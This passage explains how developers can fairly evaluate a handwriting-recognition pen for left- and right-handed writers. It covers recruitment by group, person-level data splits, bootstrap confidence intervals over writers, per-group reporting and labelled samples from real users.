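Before collecting any data, developers should decide which groups will use the product and recruit a set number of people from each, even if left-handers then make up a larger share of the sample than of the population. Prappo and colleagues, for example, recruited equal numbers of left- and right-handed writers. Developers can still estimate overall accuracy for the public by weighting each group's score by its share of the population. They should also record both groups under the same conditions, or they won't know whether differences between the writers or the recording conditions caused a gap in accuracy.

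Developers should then divide the data by person and keep the final test writers' data out of every earlier decision, including which method to use and when to stop training. If the product will ask new users for samples, the test should do the same. For instance, each test writer could copy a short text, and the developers could adapt the recogniser to it and then measure accuracy on something the person writes on another day. Without this step, a developer might release a pen based on accuracy scores that users can match only after supplying samples.

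Developers should report the accuracy for each group, the number of people in it and a confidence interval that treats the person as the unit, because thousands of letters from a few writers give much less precision than their number suggests. One way to calculate the interval is to draw writers at random from the test group, with replacement, recalculate the group's accuracy, and repeat this many times. The middle 95 per cent of the results is an approximate interval. With only nine writers it is likely to be too narrow, so developers should also publish each writer's score. When they compare two versions of a recogniser, they should test both on the same people and report the change for each group, which would show whether an update improves accuracy for right-handers but reduces it for left-handers.

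Finally, developers should collect a small labelled sample from the people who will use the product, since they may differ from the research volunteers in ways nobody thought to record. Developers need labels to measure how often the recogniser is wrong, because unlabelled signals can only show that the users are different. For a pen, labels take little work to collect, because developers can ask people to copy a set text and use that text as the label.
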